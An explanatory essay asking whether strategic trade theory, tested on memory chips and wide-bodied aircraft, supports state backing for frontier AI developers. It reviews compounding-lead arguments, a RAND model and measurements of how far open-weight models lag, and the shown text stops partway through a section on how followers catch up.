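# Does strategic trade theory apply to frontier AI? First-mover and winner-take-all claims

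## Strategic trade theory and its record in aircraft and memory chips

Strategic trade theory, developed by economists in the 1980s, concerns world markets that have room for only a few profitable sellers. Its central result is that a government can sometimes make its country richer, at another country's expense, by subsidising a national firm in such a market. Advocates of state backing for the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time) reason similarly. One of them, a commission of the US Congress, called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. Whether the theory helps their case depends on its assumptions and on how it fared when economists applied it quantitatively to the memory chip and aircraft industries.

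### Rents, and why economists distrust export subsidies

A rent is profit beyond what it takes to keep capital and skills in an industry. In the older theory of trade, exporters earn no rents because competition among many firms drives the price down to cost. A subsidy then only lowers the price that foreigners pay. If a good costs 10 to make and sells abroad for 10, a subsidy of 3 per unit lets exporters sell at 7, and competition forces them to do so. Taxpayers give 3 per unit to foreign customers, while the firms earn what they earned before.

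The newer theory starts from industries where competition does not erode high profits because large-scale production is so much cheaper. In *Is Free Trade Passé?*, the economist Paul Krugman (1987) describes the extreme case, a world market that is very profitable for one producer but in which two would both lose money. The firm that establishes itself there earns a rent, or unusually high profit, that no competitor will erode, and a country gains if that firm is its own. Strategic trade policy uses subsidies or trade barriers to try to shift such rents from foreign firms to domestic ones.

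Krugman separates this argument from an older case for intervention based on spillovers. A spillover is a gain from one firm's research or production that reaches others who did not pay for it, as when competitors take a new product apart to see how it works. Firms that cannot keep the full benefit of their research will do too little of it, so a subsidy may be worthwhile even where there are no rents to capture. The subsidising country keeps the benefit if the knowledge stays within its borders, but if the knowledge spreads abroad, other countries share the gain and have less reason to object to the subsidy.

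### The Brander-Spencer model

James Brander and Barbara Spencer published the standard model of rent-shifting in 1985. In their model, one home firm and one foreign firm make the same good and sell it only in a third country. Because there are no customers at home, the national gain is the home firm's profit minus the cost of any subsidy it receives. Each firm chooses how much to sell while taking the other's quantity as given, which economists call Cournot competition.

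To illustrate the mechanism, suppose the price exceeds unit cost by 12 minus the two firms' total output. If the foreign firm sells *f* and the home firm sells *h*, the home firm earns *h*(12 − *h* − *f*), which is highest at *h* = (12 − *f*)/2. Likewise, the foreign firm does best at *f* = (12 − *h*)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm sells 4, which leaves a margin of 4 per unit and a profit of 16 each.

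Now suppose the home government pays its firm 3 per unit. The home firm's best choice becomes (15 − *f*)/2 and the foreign firm's rule does not change, so the home firm produces 6 and the foreign firm 3. The margin, excluding the subsidy, falls to 3. The home firm earns 36, of which 18 comes from taxpayers, so the country's net gain is 18, up from 16 without the subsidy. The foreign firm's profit falls to 9.

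| | Home sales | Foreign sales | Price above unit cost | Home gain, net of subsidy | Foreign gain, net of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Home subsidy of 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both subsidise at 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The gain comes from changing what the rival expects the home firm to sell, not from the money itself. Without a subsidy, the home firm could still announce that it will sell 6, hoping that its rival cuts its sales to 3. The rival would have no reason to believe this, because against sales of 3 the home firm would do better to sell 4.5. The subsidy makes the threat credible by making 6 the home firm's own best choice. For this to work, the government has to commit to the subsidy before the firms decide how much to sell.

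The gain is also small relative to the subsidy, since the government spends 18 to make the country better off by 2. The other government also has reason to respond with its own subsidy. Each government's best subsidy is a quarter of the difference between 12 and the other's subsidy, so if both subsidize, they end up at 2.4 each. Both countries then get 11.52, which is 28 percent less than if neither had subsidized, and only the customers in the third country gain.

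Two years earlier, Spencer and Brander's *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983) had applied the same reasoning to research subsidies, so the argument does not require a government to subsidize exports directly.

### The entry game

The subsidy in the worked case changes how much each firm sells, but in Krugman's best-known example it determines which firms enter the market. Boeing and Airbus can each build a 150-seat aircraft, and again all the customers live outside the firms' home countries. A sole producer earns 100 above the normal return on capital. If both produce, each loses 5.

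| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing produces | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

If Boeing has a head start and commits itself first, Airbus stays out and Boeing takes the 100. Suppose instead that, before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus 10 for producing the plane, whatever Boeing does. Airbus now earns 5 even if Boeing produces too, so it will enter. Boeing knows this and expects to lose 5 if it produces, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, and Europe gains 100 after subtracting the subsidy of 10.

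This result makes the theory attractive to people who want subsidies, but it depends on the exact payoffs. If Boeing would earn 5 instead of losing 5 against a rival, it produces regardless of the subsidy. Airbus then earns 5 only because taxpayers gave it 10, and Europe is 5 worse off. Even with the original payoffs, Europe and the United States each lose 5 if Washington matches the subsidy. A government therefore needs to know the rival's costs fairly precisely, but the rival has every reason to exaggerate its strength.

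A subsidy also harms other domestic industries. The subsidised sector bids up the price of domestic resources, which puts home firms in other sectors at a disadvantage against their foreign rivals, as Krugman points out in a passage reproduced by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2019). A government cannot subsidise every sector, so it has to know which sector's rents are worth more than those the country will forfeit elsewhere.

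### When the best subsidy is a tax

The Brander-Spencer result also depends on how firms compete. In *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986), Eaton and Grossman showed that a subsidy is often right when firms choose quantities, but an export tax is generally right when they choose prices.

Suppose two firms compete on price, selling similar but not identical products. Each sells 12 units minus its own price plus its rival's price, with prices measured above unit cost. Without government intervention, each charges 12, sells 12 units and earns 144. If the home government pays its firm a subsidy of 3 per unit, the firm cuts its price to 10, the foreign firm cuts its own to 11, and the home country earns 130 after subtracting the subsidy. If the government instead taxes its firm 9 per unit, the firm raises its price to 18, the foreign firm raises its own to 15, and the home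 country collects 162 in profit and tax revenue. The subsidy backfires because the foreign firm responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, whereas a rival competing on quantity would respond to the home firm's expansion by cutting output.

In the 1983 working-paper version, Eaton and Grossman found that if firms correctly anticipate each other's responses, free trade is best for a country with one home firm and an export tax is best for a country with more than one, again assuming no customers at home. Several home firms compete with one another for the same foreign buyers, and a subsidy would intensify that competition. A government therefore needs to know how firms in the industry compete, which is often hard to establish, before it can tell even whether to subsidize or tax exports.

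### Memory chips

Memory chips seemed a natural case for the theory because of learning by doing, in which costs fall or quality rises as a producer's cumulative output or use grows. When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 95 percent of the chips may not work. Engineers then adjust temperature, timing and the strength of chemical solutions, largely by trial and error, and the share of working chips rises. A firm that sells more learns faster, so a government that reserves the home market for its own firms may also help them export.

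Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, asked whether this explains Japan's success with the 16K memory chip, the first that Japan exported on a large scale. They modelled the market of 1978 to 1983 with six identical American firms and three identical Japanese firms. They took estimates of demand, transport costs and learning from industry studies, and set the remaining parameters so that the model reproduced actual prices and market shares. American firms held 88 percent of their home market and 72 percent of third markets but only about 13 percent of Japan's. The model reproduced that gap only with a hidden Japanese barrier equivalent to a 26 percent tariff.

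They then removed the barrier, and no Japanese firm entered the market. Without a protected home market, the Japanese firms would have sold less, which would have raised their costs and reduced their sales further. Seven American firms would have supplied both countries. On this evidence, protection created an export industry.

In the model, protection also made Japan poorer. Japan's national welfare, which is buyers' surplus plus firms' profits, was 698 on the model's scale with protection and 739 under free trade, a difference of about 6 percent. U.S. welfare was also lower with protection, at 1,652 compared with 1,829. Japanese buyers paid an average of $1.47 per chip instead of $1.37, and Japan gained no rents to offset the higher price. In a third run, with each country blocking the other's chips, the price in Japan rose to $2.19 and both countries did worse than under the actual policy.

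The absence of rents is partly an assumption of the model, however. Baldwin and Krugman had no cost data, so they inferred costs by assuming that firms just broke even. They also had to assume that firms competed much less fiercely than in the Cournot model, under which only about two firms could have covered their costs. They called the work a preliminary attempt and left out spillovers. If making memory chips taught Japanese industry things it could use elsewhere, the policy might have benefited Japan overall.

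Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated those spillovers using quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of memory chip. They defined a firm's experience as its own cumulative output, plus a fraction of the output of other firms in its country and a separate fraction of the output of foreign firms, and estimated both fractions from the data. Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience. The fractions averaged 0.28 for domestic rivals and 0.32 for foreign ones, so a firm learned roughly three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm, whether domestic or foreign.

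Most of the learning from an extra chip stayed inside the firm that made it, as the theory requires for an early lead to be worth something. But the rest of the world typically made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so in total a firm learned more from others than from itself. That learning spread to foreign firms as readily as to domestic ones. Irwin and Klenow concluded that a country that subsidises its chipmakers is partly paying for "an international public good".

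A lead in one generation of chips also carried over poorly to the next. Experience with the previous chip had an economically significant effect in only two of seven cases. Seven new firms entered successfully between the 16K and the 64K chip, while five left. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so any advantage a government bought would soon have expired.

Irwin and Klenow also lacked cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares by assuming Cournot competition. Their more general method gave spillover estimates too imprecise to be of much use, and the sharper figures come from a simplified version. The foreign fraction ranges from 0.23 to 0.40 depending on how buyers are assumed to respond to price, though foreign spillovers stay at least as large as domestic ones on average. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the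 same industry, allowed for firms that make several kinds of chip at once and found weaker learning as a result, which would make a head start worth less.

Retaliation also happened in practice. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, the Japanese government had to press its firms to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for two generations of chips, the effect was similar to a 25 percent rise in Japanese producers' costs.

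### Wide-bodied aircraft

Aircraft are closer to the textbook case. Developing one costs billions, a successful design sells for about twenty years, and competition between two similar planes can ruin both makers, as it nearly did with the DC-10 and the L-1011 in the 1970s. In 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to pay the whole development cost of the European wide-bodied jet that became the Airbus A300, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*.

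Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, simulated Airbus's rivalry with the Boeing 767. In the simulation, each aircraft type costs $1.5 billion to develop, and production costs fall by 0.2 percent for every 1 percent rise in cumulative output. Airbus is the only seller from 1979 until Boeing enters in 1982. To reproduce actual prices and market shares, they had to set Airbus's production costs 17 percent higher than Boeing's for the same number of planes. They then removed Airbus, leaving Boeing with a monopoly. The table gives the results of their preferred version, which uses a 5 percent discount rate, in millions of 1974 dollars.

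| Effect of Airbus's entry | Gain to buyers | Subsidy or lost profit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,434 | −1,471 | −37 |
| United States | 2,298 | −5,277 | −2,979 |
| Rest of the world | 1,805 | 0 | 1,805 |

Europe roughly broke even, the United States lost about $3 billion, and countries that built no aircraft did best. The three rows add up to a loss of $1.2 billion for the world. Europe captured no rents, because the subsidy did not keep Boeing out of the market. Airbus lost money, Boeing still made some, and Europeans benefited through cheaper aircraft. Baldwin and Krugman concluded that models that leave out home customers, as both the Brander-Spencer model and the entry game do, are likely to mislead in real cases.

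Europe's result is close enough to zero that modest changes in assumptions flip its sign. At a discount rate of 3 percent, Europe gains about half a billion dollars, and at 10 percent it loses almost $0.9 billion. If airlines are less sensitive to price than the central case assumes, the subsidy shrinks to $301 million and European buyers gain nearly $2 billion. In the preferred version, the United States loses under all these assumptions.

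Richard Harris and Catherine Mann raised important objections in comments published with Baldwin and Krugman's chapter. Harris noted that the size of the subsidy is inferred from the model, not measured, that the model has no spillovers between firms, and that military work arguably subsidised Boeing too. Mann argued that aircraft makers learn across generations of planes, so a first model might lose money and still be a sound investment. Gernot Klepper, who also studied Airbus's entry, pointed to another kind of public support, the exchange-rate guarantees for German Airbus.

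Mann's point looks stronger in hindsight. Airbus became one of the world's leading manufacturers, which Works in Progress attributes mainly to its attention to what airlines wanted. Its later 150-seat plane, the A320, may also have fit the entry game more closely, since Boeing and McDonnell Douglas at first chose not to challenge it directly. A simulation of one aircraft cannot show whether the whole programme repaid its cost, and neither can commercial success, since a firm can prosper on money that would have earned more elsewhere.

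Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, used estimates from actual aircraft sales between 1969 and 1998 instead of simulations. In 1992 the United States and Europe agreed to limit subsidies, capping direct support at 33 percent of development costs. Aircraft prices then rose by about 3.7 percent, after controlling for growth, oil prices, market concentration and a time trend. The study found no statistically significant evidence that Airbus's prices rose more than Boeing's. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, something else around 1992 may have contributed to the increase. If the agreement caused it, part of the earlier subsidies had been going to airlines through lower prices, wherever they were based.

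Irwin and Pavcnik also found that, leaving learning aside, the average margin on a wide-bodied plane fell from 36 percent of its price in the early 1970s to 15 percent in the late 1990s, even though the number of manufacturers had shrunk. They forecast that the A380, the very large jet that Airbus was then developing with government money, could take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range market from the Boeing 747 and would take even more from Airbus's own existing planes. They found mixed evidence on whether aircraft makers compete on price or quantity, which decides between a tax and a subsidy. Heavy discounting suggests price competition, while limits on factory capacity at times suggest quantity competition.

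### Five conditions

Lower prices for home customers can sometimes justify a subsidy on their own, as they nearly did for the A300. Five conditions must hold for a subsidy to pay off through the rents and learning described in strategic trade theory.

1. The rents last. They have to outlive the time that it takes to earn back the subsidy, including the early years of losses.
2. Sellers are few and remain few. If high profits draw in new firms, or if several subsidised home firms undercut each other abroad, customers end up with the money.
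3. Learning stays at home. Knowledge that reaches foreign rivals as quickly as domestic ones lowers their costs at the subsidising country's expense.
4. The subsidy changes what firms do. It has to bring about an investment that the home firm would not otherwise have made, or a retreat that the foreign firm would not otherwise have chosen. Failing that, it is a gift to shareholders.
5. Other governments do not match it. In the worked case above, matching turns a gain of 2 into a loss of about 4.5 for each country.

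## The case for state backing: a lead that compounds

Most of these conditions would be easier to meet if a lead in frontier AI widened over time instead of eroding. Rents would last, and another government's matching subsidy might come too late. The strongest arguments for state backing rest on this possibility, although their proponents cite security more often than profit.

### What the advocates want

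The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. The top recommendation of 32 in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that lawmakers create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher bar.

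The recommendation included no dollar figure. It called for giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". He said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He also thought the United States should expect China's progress to surprise it at any time. Neither he nor his colleague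 Randall Schriver explained in that interview why the first mover would stay ahead.

The evidence for a race was thin too. The 2024 report runs to nearly 800 pages but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said publicly that China was racing towards AGI, but the report contains no evidence for this. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and that AGI is not their goal. If he is right, there is less reason for urgency, and an American programme might prompt China to start racing.

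Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller argument in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published five months before the Commission's report. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Developers could then run millions of copies, which might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He argued that whoever did this first would gain overwhelming military and economic superiority, so a lead of a year or two, or even months, could be decisive. He doubted that private companies could protect their secrets from foreign spies, and expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028. In this argument, the state mainly contributes security and coordination, and private investors supply much of the money.

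The US government now makes the broader claim that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will "set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards" (*America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, following an executive order that the White House announced in September (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).) On this view, the advantage comes from size and doesn't depend on reaching AGI first. The policies on the site include faster permits for data centres, exports of American chips and models to allies, and the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies and national laboratories to work on scientific problems. None of them commits the government to building AGI itself.

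The Commission has since put forward other ideas. After its 2025 report, Kuiken and another commissioner argued in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* for a single agency to run export controls and sanctions. Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair when USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission wants independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. These measures restrict China's developers and protect American supply rather than paying American developers to go faster.

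### Three ways for a lead to feed on itself

In Aschenbrenner's essay, a lead compounds through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A developer with the best models uses them to design the next generation, which speeds up its research. The lead lasts only if a follower cannot do the same with slightly older models, and that depends largely on how far behind the follower is.

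A lead could also grow through use. Customers reveal where a model fails, the developer trains on what it learns, and the better model attracts more customers. This is learning by doing, as in memory chips, but the advantage goes to the most widely used model, which may not be the most capable. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's open models, describes how this works in China's favour. Cheap open models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots, and generate real-world data that American developers cannot easily replicate, even if their models do better on benchmarks.

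The remaining mechanism is money, since a leader with more income can buy more compute (the capacity to train and run models) and use it to earn still more. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do this work, against China's 4.6 million. American chips were also better. But CSIS argued that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough of its compute, which the totals don't show. America's stock is split among several competing developers, so a country with a third as many chips could still equip one developer on a comparable scale.

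### RAND's model of a decisive lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 study by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the research organisation RAND, combines all three mechanisms in one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A first-mover advantage is a temporary head start that may or may not become decisive.

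The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower imitates and invests. But deployment also improves technology through learning, better technology encourages deployment, and higher income pays for hardware, all of which counteract the shrinking. The gaps are measured in logarithms, so doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

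Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the head start is over. Call the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*. Then

change in *x* per year = β*z* − *ax*

change in *z* per year = ρ*x* − *bz*

where β is the strength of learning from use, ρ is how strongly better technology drives deployment, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two gaps decay. For a given *x*, the deployment gap settles where ρ*x* = *bz*, at *z* = ρ*x*/*b*. Learning then adds βρ*x*/*b* to the technology gap each year, while imitation removes *ax*. The lead grows if the addition is larger, which means

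βρ > *ab*.

A lead can compound even if technology leaks to the follower every year, as long as learning and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough.

When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot deploy as much AI as it would like, so the feedback loop has to work through investment. Let μ measure how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap, and let *c* be the rate at which the hardware gap decays. If capital also adjusts quickly, the lead grows when βμ > *a*(*c* − μ). The table applies both conditions to three of Sytsma's illustrative cases.

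| Case | βρ | *ab* | Lead if hardware is plentiful | βμ | *a*(*c* − μ) | Lead if hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Grows | 0.09 | 0.02 | Grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Grows | 0.01 | 0.015 | Shrinks |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Shrinks | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Shrinks |

In the "development flywheel" case, learning and deployment effects are very strong (0.9 each), while the technology and deployment gaps decay at 20 percent a year. The gap would eventually double about once a year if hardware is plentiful, or about every four and a half years if it is scarce. In the "scaling wall" case, learning is weak and gaps decay at 25 percent a year, so the lead fades.

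The argument for a subsidy is strongest in the "stable gap" case. Only the shortage of hardware stops the lead from growing, and the lead shrinks so slowly that it would take about 30 years to halve. Raising μ from 0.05 to just above 0.064 would make the lead grow. By Sytsma's scaling, that means spending about 6.4 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure instead of 5 percent. A government could in principle fund the difference, but worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 was only about 0.4 percent of world GDP.

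### What the simulations depend on

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. In each of the eight combinations, between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged. Between 39 and 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

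A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged, because the feedback determines whether a gap keeps growing. In this model, a subsidy that only adds a few months at the frontier cannot make a fading lead permanent. To do that, it would have to change the feedback, for example by raising reinvestment.

The shares depend above all on the range Sytsma chose for one parameter, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. They are not probabilities, and he does not present them as forecasts. The equations above write this effect as −*a*, but it can also be positive, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research enough for the gap to widen by itself. Sytsma drew the parameter uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of draws assume self-reinforcing progress. All of those runs diverge, because nothing else in the model is strong enough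 to stop the gap from widening.

Self-reinforcing progress was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 percent. About 78 percent of runs with self-reinforcing progress reached that gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of runs without it. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a 10 percent chance and kept everything else the same would expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time. More than half of the runs without self-reinforcement converged.

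The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves as fast as if developers' compute doubled every six months, and assumes that automated research would quadruple this pace. He also assumes that half of the extra progress matters for quality and that the leader keeps a quarter of it as a lasting gap. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down. If rivals could copy all the extra progress, the figure would be zero. In memory chips, knowledge reached foreign firms as readily as domestic ones, which is a discouraging precedent.

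The model also uses the figure as the rate at which the gap compounds, but the calculation gives the amount that automated research would add to the leader's advantage each year. The modeled gap therefore keeps growing even if the follower automates its own research, which would end the annual addition.

Sytsma also simulated countermeasures by the follower, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Medium-strength restrictions on the leader's chips and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it. He did not simulate subsidies to the leader.

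Sytsma lists several limitations that matter for strategic trade policy. He assumes that no firm has market power, so the model has no rents for a subsidy to capture. One economy outgrows another in the model, but this could happen even if AI developers earned very little. The model also has no explicit trade in goods and services between the two economies, so the follower cannot rent the leader's AI models. In practice, renting is an obvious way to deploy good AI without building it. Sytsma acknowledges that such trade might benefit both sides and reduce the follower's incentive to develop its own AI.

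Sytsma models technology transfer only as a constant rate of decay. Imitation might speed up as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. He notes that allowing for this would make divergence less common and cap the gap, though at a very high level. He also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its developers keep it under control, so the results describe a world that already has AGI.

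### Full self-improvement and the compute gap

The parameter that dominates RAND's results is also central to the current dispute over American technology controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. Developers have used AI for years to write code and optimise chip operations. Rhodium judges that "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near. The dispute is over whether reaching it would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have only gradual effects.

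Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and many advocates of tight controls think the United States has a limited time to use its compute lead. Anthropic also wants speed limits on frontier development because it considers full self-improvement dangerous, but it argues that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. He and others who share his view think tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance sooner, while continued sales would keep it dependent on American compute. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips, as Anthropic does in having weaker competitors.

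Rhodium Group estimated how each policy would affect the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. In the permissive scenario, Chinese firms rent American compute through American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 if China struggles to expand its own chip production and to 3 if it succeeds. In the strict scenario, the government closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip. This raises the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. By 2030 it rises to 17 if Chinese production expands slowly or falls to 5 if it expands quickly.

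Strict controls with fast Chinese production lead to the same ratio in 2030 as permissive controls with slow production. If controls also speed up China's own production, as Huang's side predicts, much of their effect could be gone by then. Advocates of controls can reply that 2030 is too late to matter if full self-improvement arrives while the ratio is still 12. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

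## The case against: fast copying, open weights and easy switching

Sceptics accept that the best models are clearly ahead at any given time, but doubt that a lead lasts long enough for anyone to collect much rent from it. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Alvin Graylin, applies this argument to geopolitics. Graylin is an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He argues that AI development has no finish line, only advances that competitors can replicate, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. He estimates that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three months, even as the United States tightened its chip controls.

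The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that AI developers are stuck between suppliers that face little competition, such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, and customers who can leave at any time. A company that sends requests to a language model can change supplier by editing a setting, whereas a Facebook user stays because friends are there. If the leading developers all raised their prices, customers could fall back on open-weight models. AI could therefore create enormous value and leave its developers with little of it.

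### How far behind the followers are

Analysts measure a follower's lag by finding the date when a leading model first reached the follower's score on some test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best publicly available model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

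A lag measured this way grows by one day each day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Since 2024, several flagship open-weight models have come out roughly two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was 130 days behind.

Other analysts have applied the same idea to different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index, and its researcher Alexander Barry looked at hacking ability separately in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it had fixed in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks with public questions to those with secret questions.

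| Follower | Test | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Artificial Analysis index | 6 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu | Hacking index | 6–7 | Barry |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | 2 | CAISI |
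| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that CAISI chose | 8 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. In competition mathematics, DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent. On a secret test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. When the leader is already near 100 percent, a follower can seem to have caught up simply because the test has no harder questions. Developers can also prepare their models, deliberately or not, more easily for public tests than for secret ones.

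CAISI used a method from school testing to combine its benchmark results into one score for each model. The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

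These estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2, which is inside that interval.

Predictions that the lag will vanish have been inaccurate so far. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's headline index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on that date, the same day as Raschka's measurement. Dborin did not believe the projection himself, and found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

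By late 2026, the lag was probably three or four months on general tests and six months or more on some harder or secret ones, so Graylin's estimate of two to three months looks low. But even eight months is short compared with the three to five years that a memory chip generation lasts, or the twenty years that a successful aircraft stays on sale.

No single developer has those months to itself, either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each led for about a year, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), but the best model has changed more often since the spring of 2024. American developers as a group can stay ahead of Chinese ones while competing away one another's profits.

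Advocates of state backing have two good replies. The first is that developers may have stronger models than they release, as Raschka acknowledges. A developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, although the model makes little difference to rents from sales because customers cannot buy it.

The other reply is that a short lag matters more when progress is fast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so the leaders can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to two months and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks 4.6 times as long. A lead of a few months could then become decisive,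 as it does in RAND's simulations with self-reinforcing progress. However, Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also found that open-weight models were improving faster on this measure, doubling their task length every 3.9 months.

### How followers catch up

According to Graylin, Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed technical papers with each major model. Researchers who change employers also take unpublished know-how with them.

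Distillation is more direct. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the rival's abilities without the research that produced them. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distil American models. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. Graylin finds that conclusion hard to justify, because most laboratories distil from one another and about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China.

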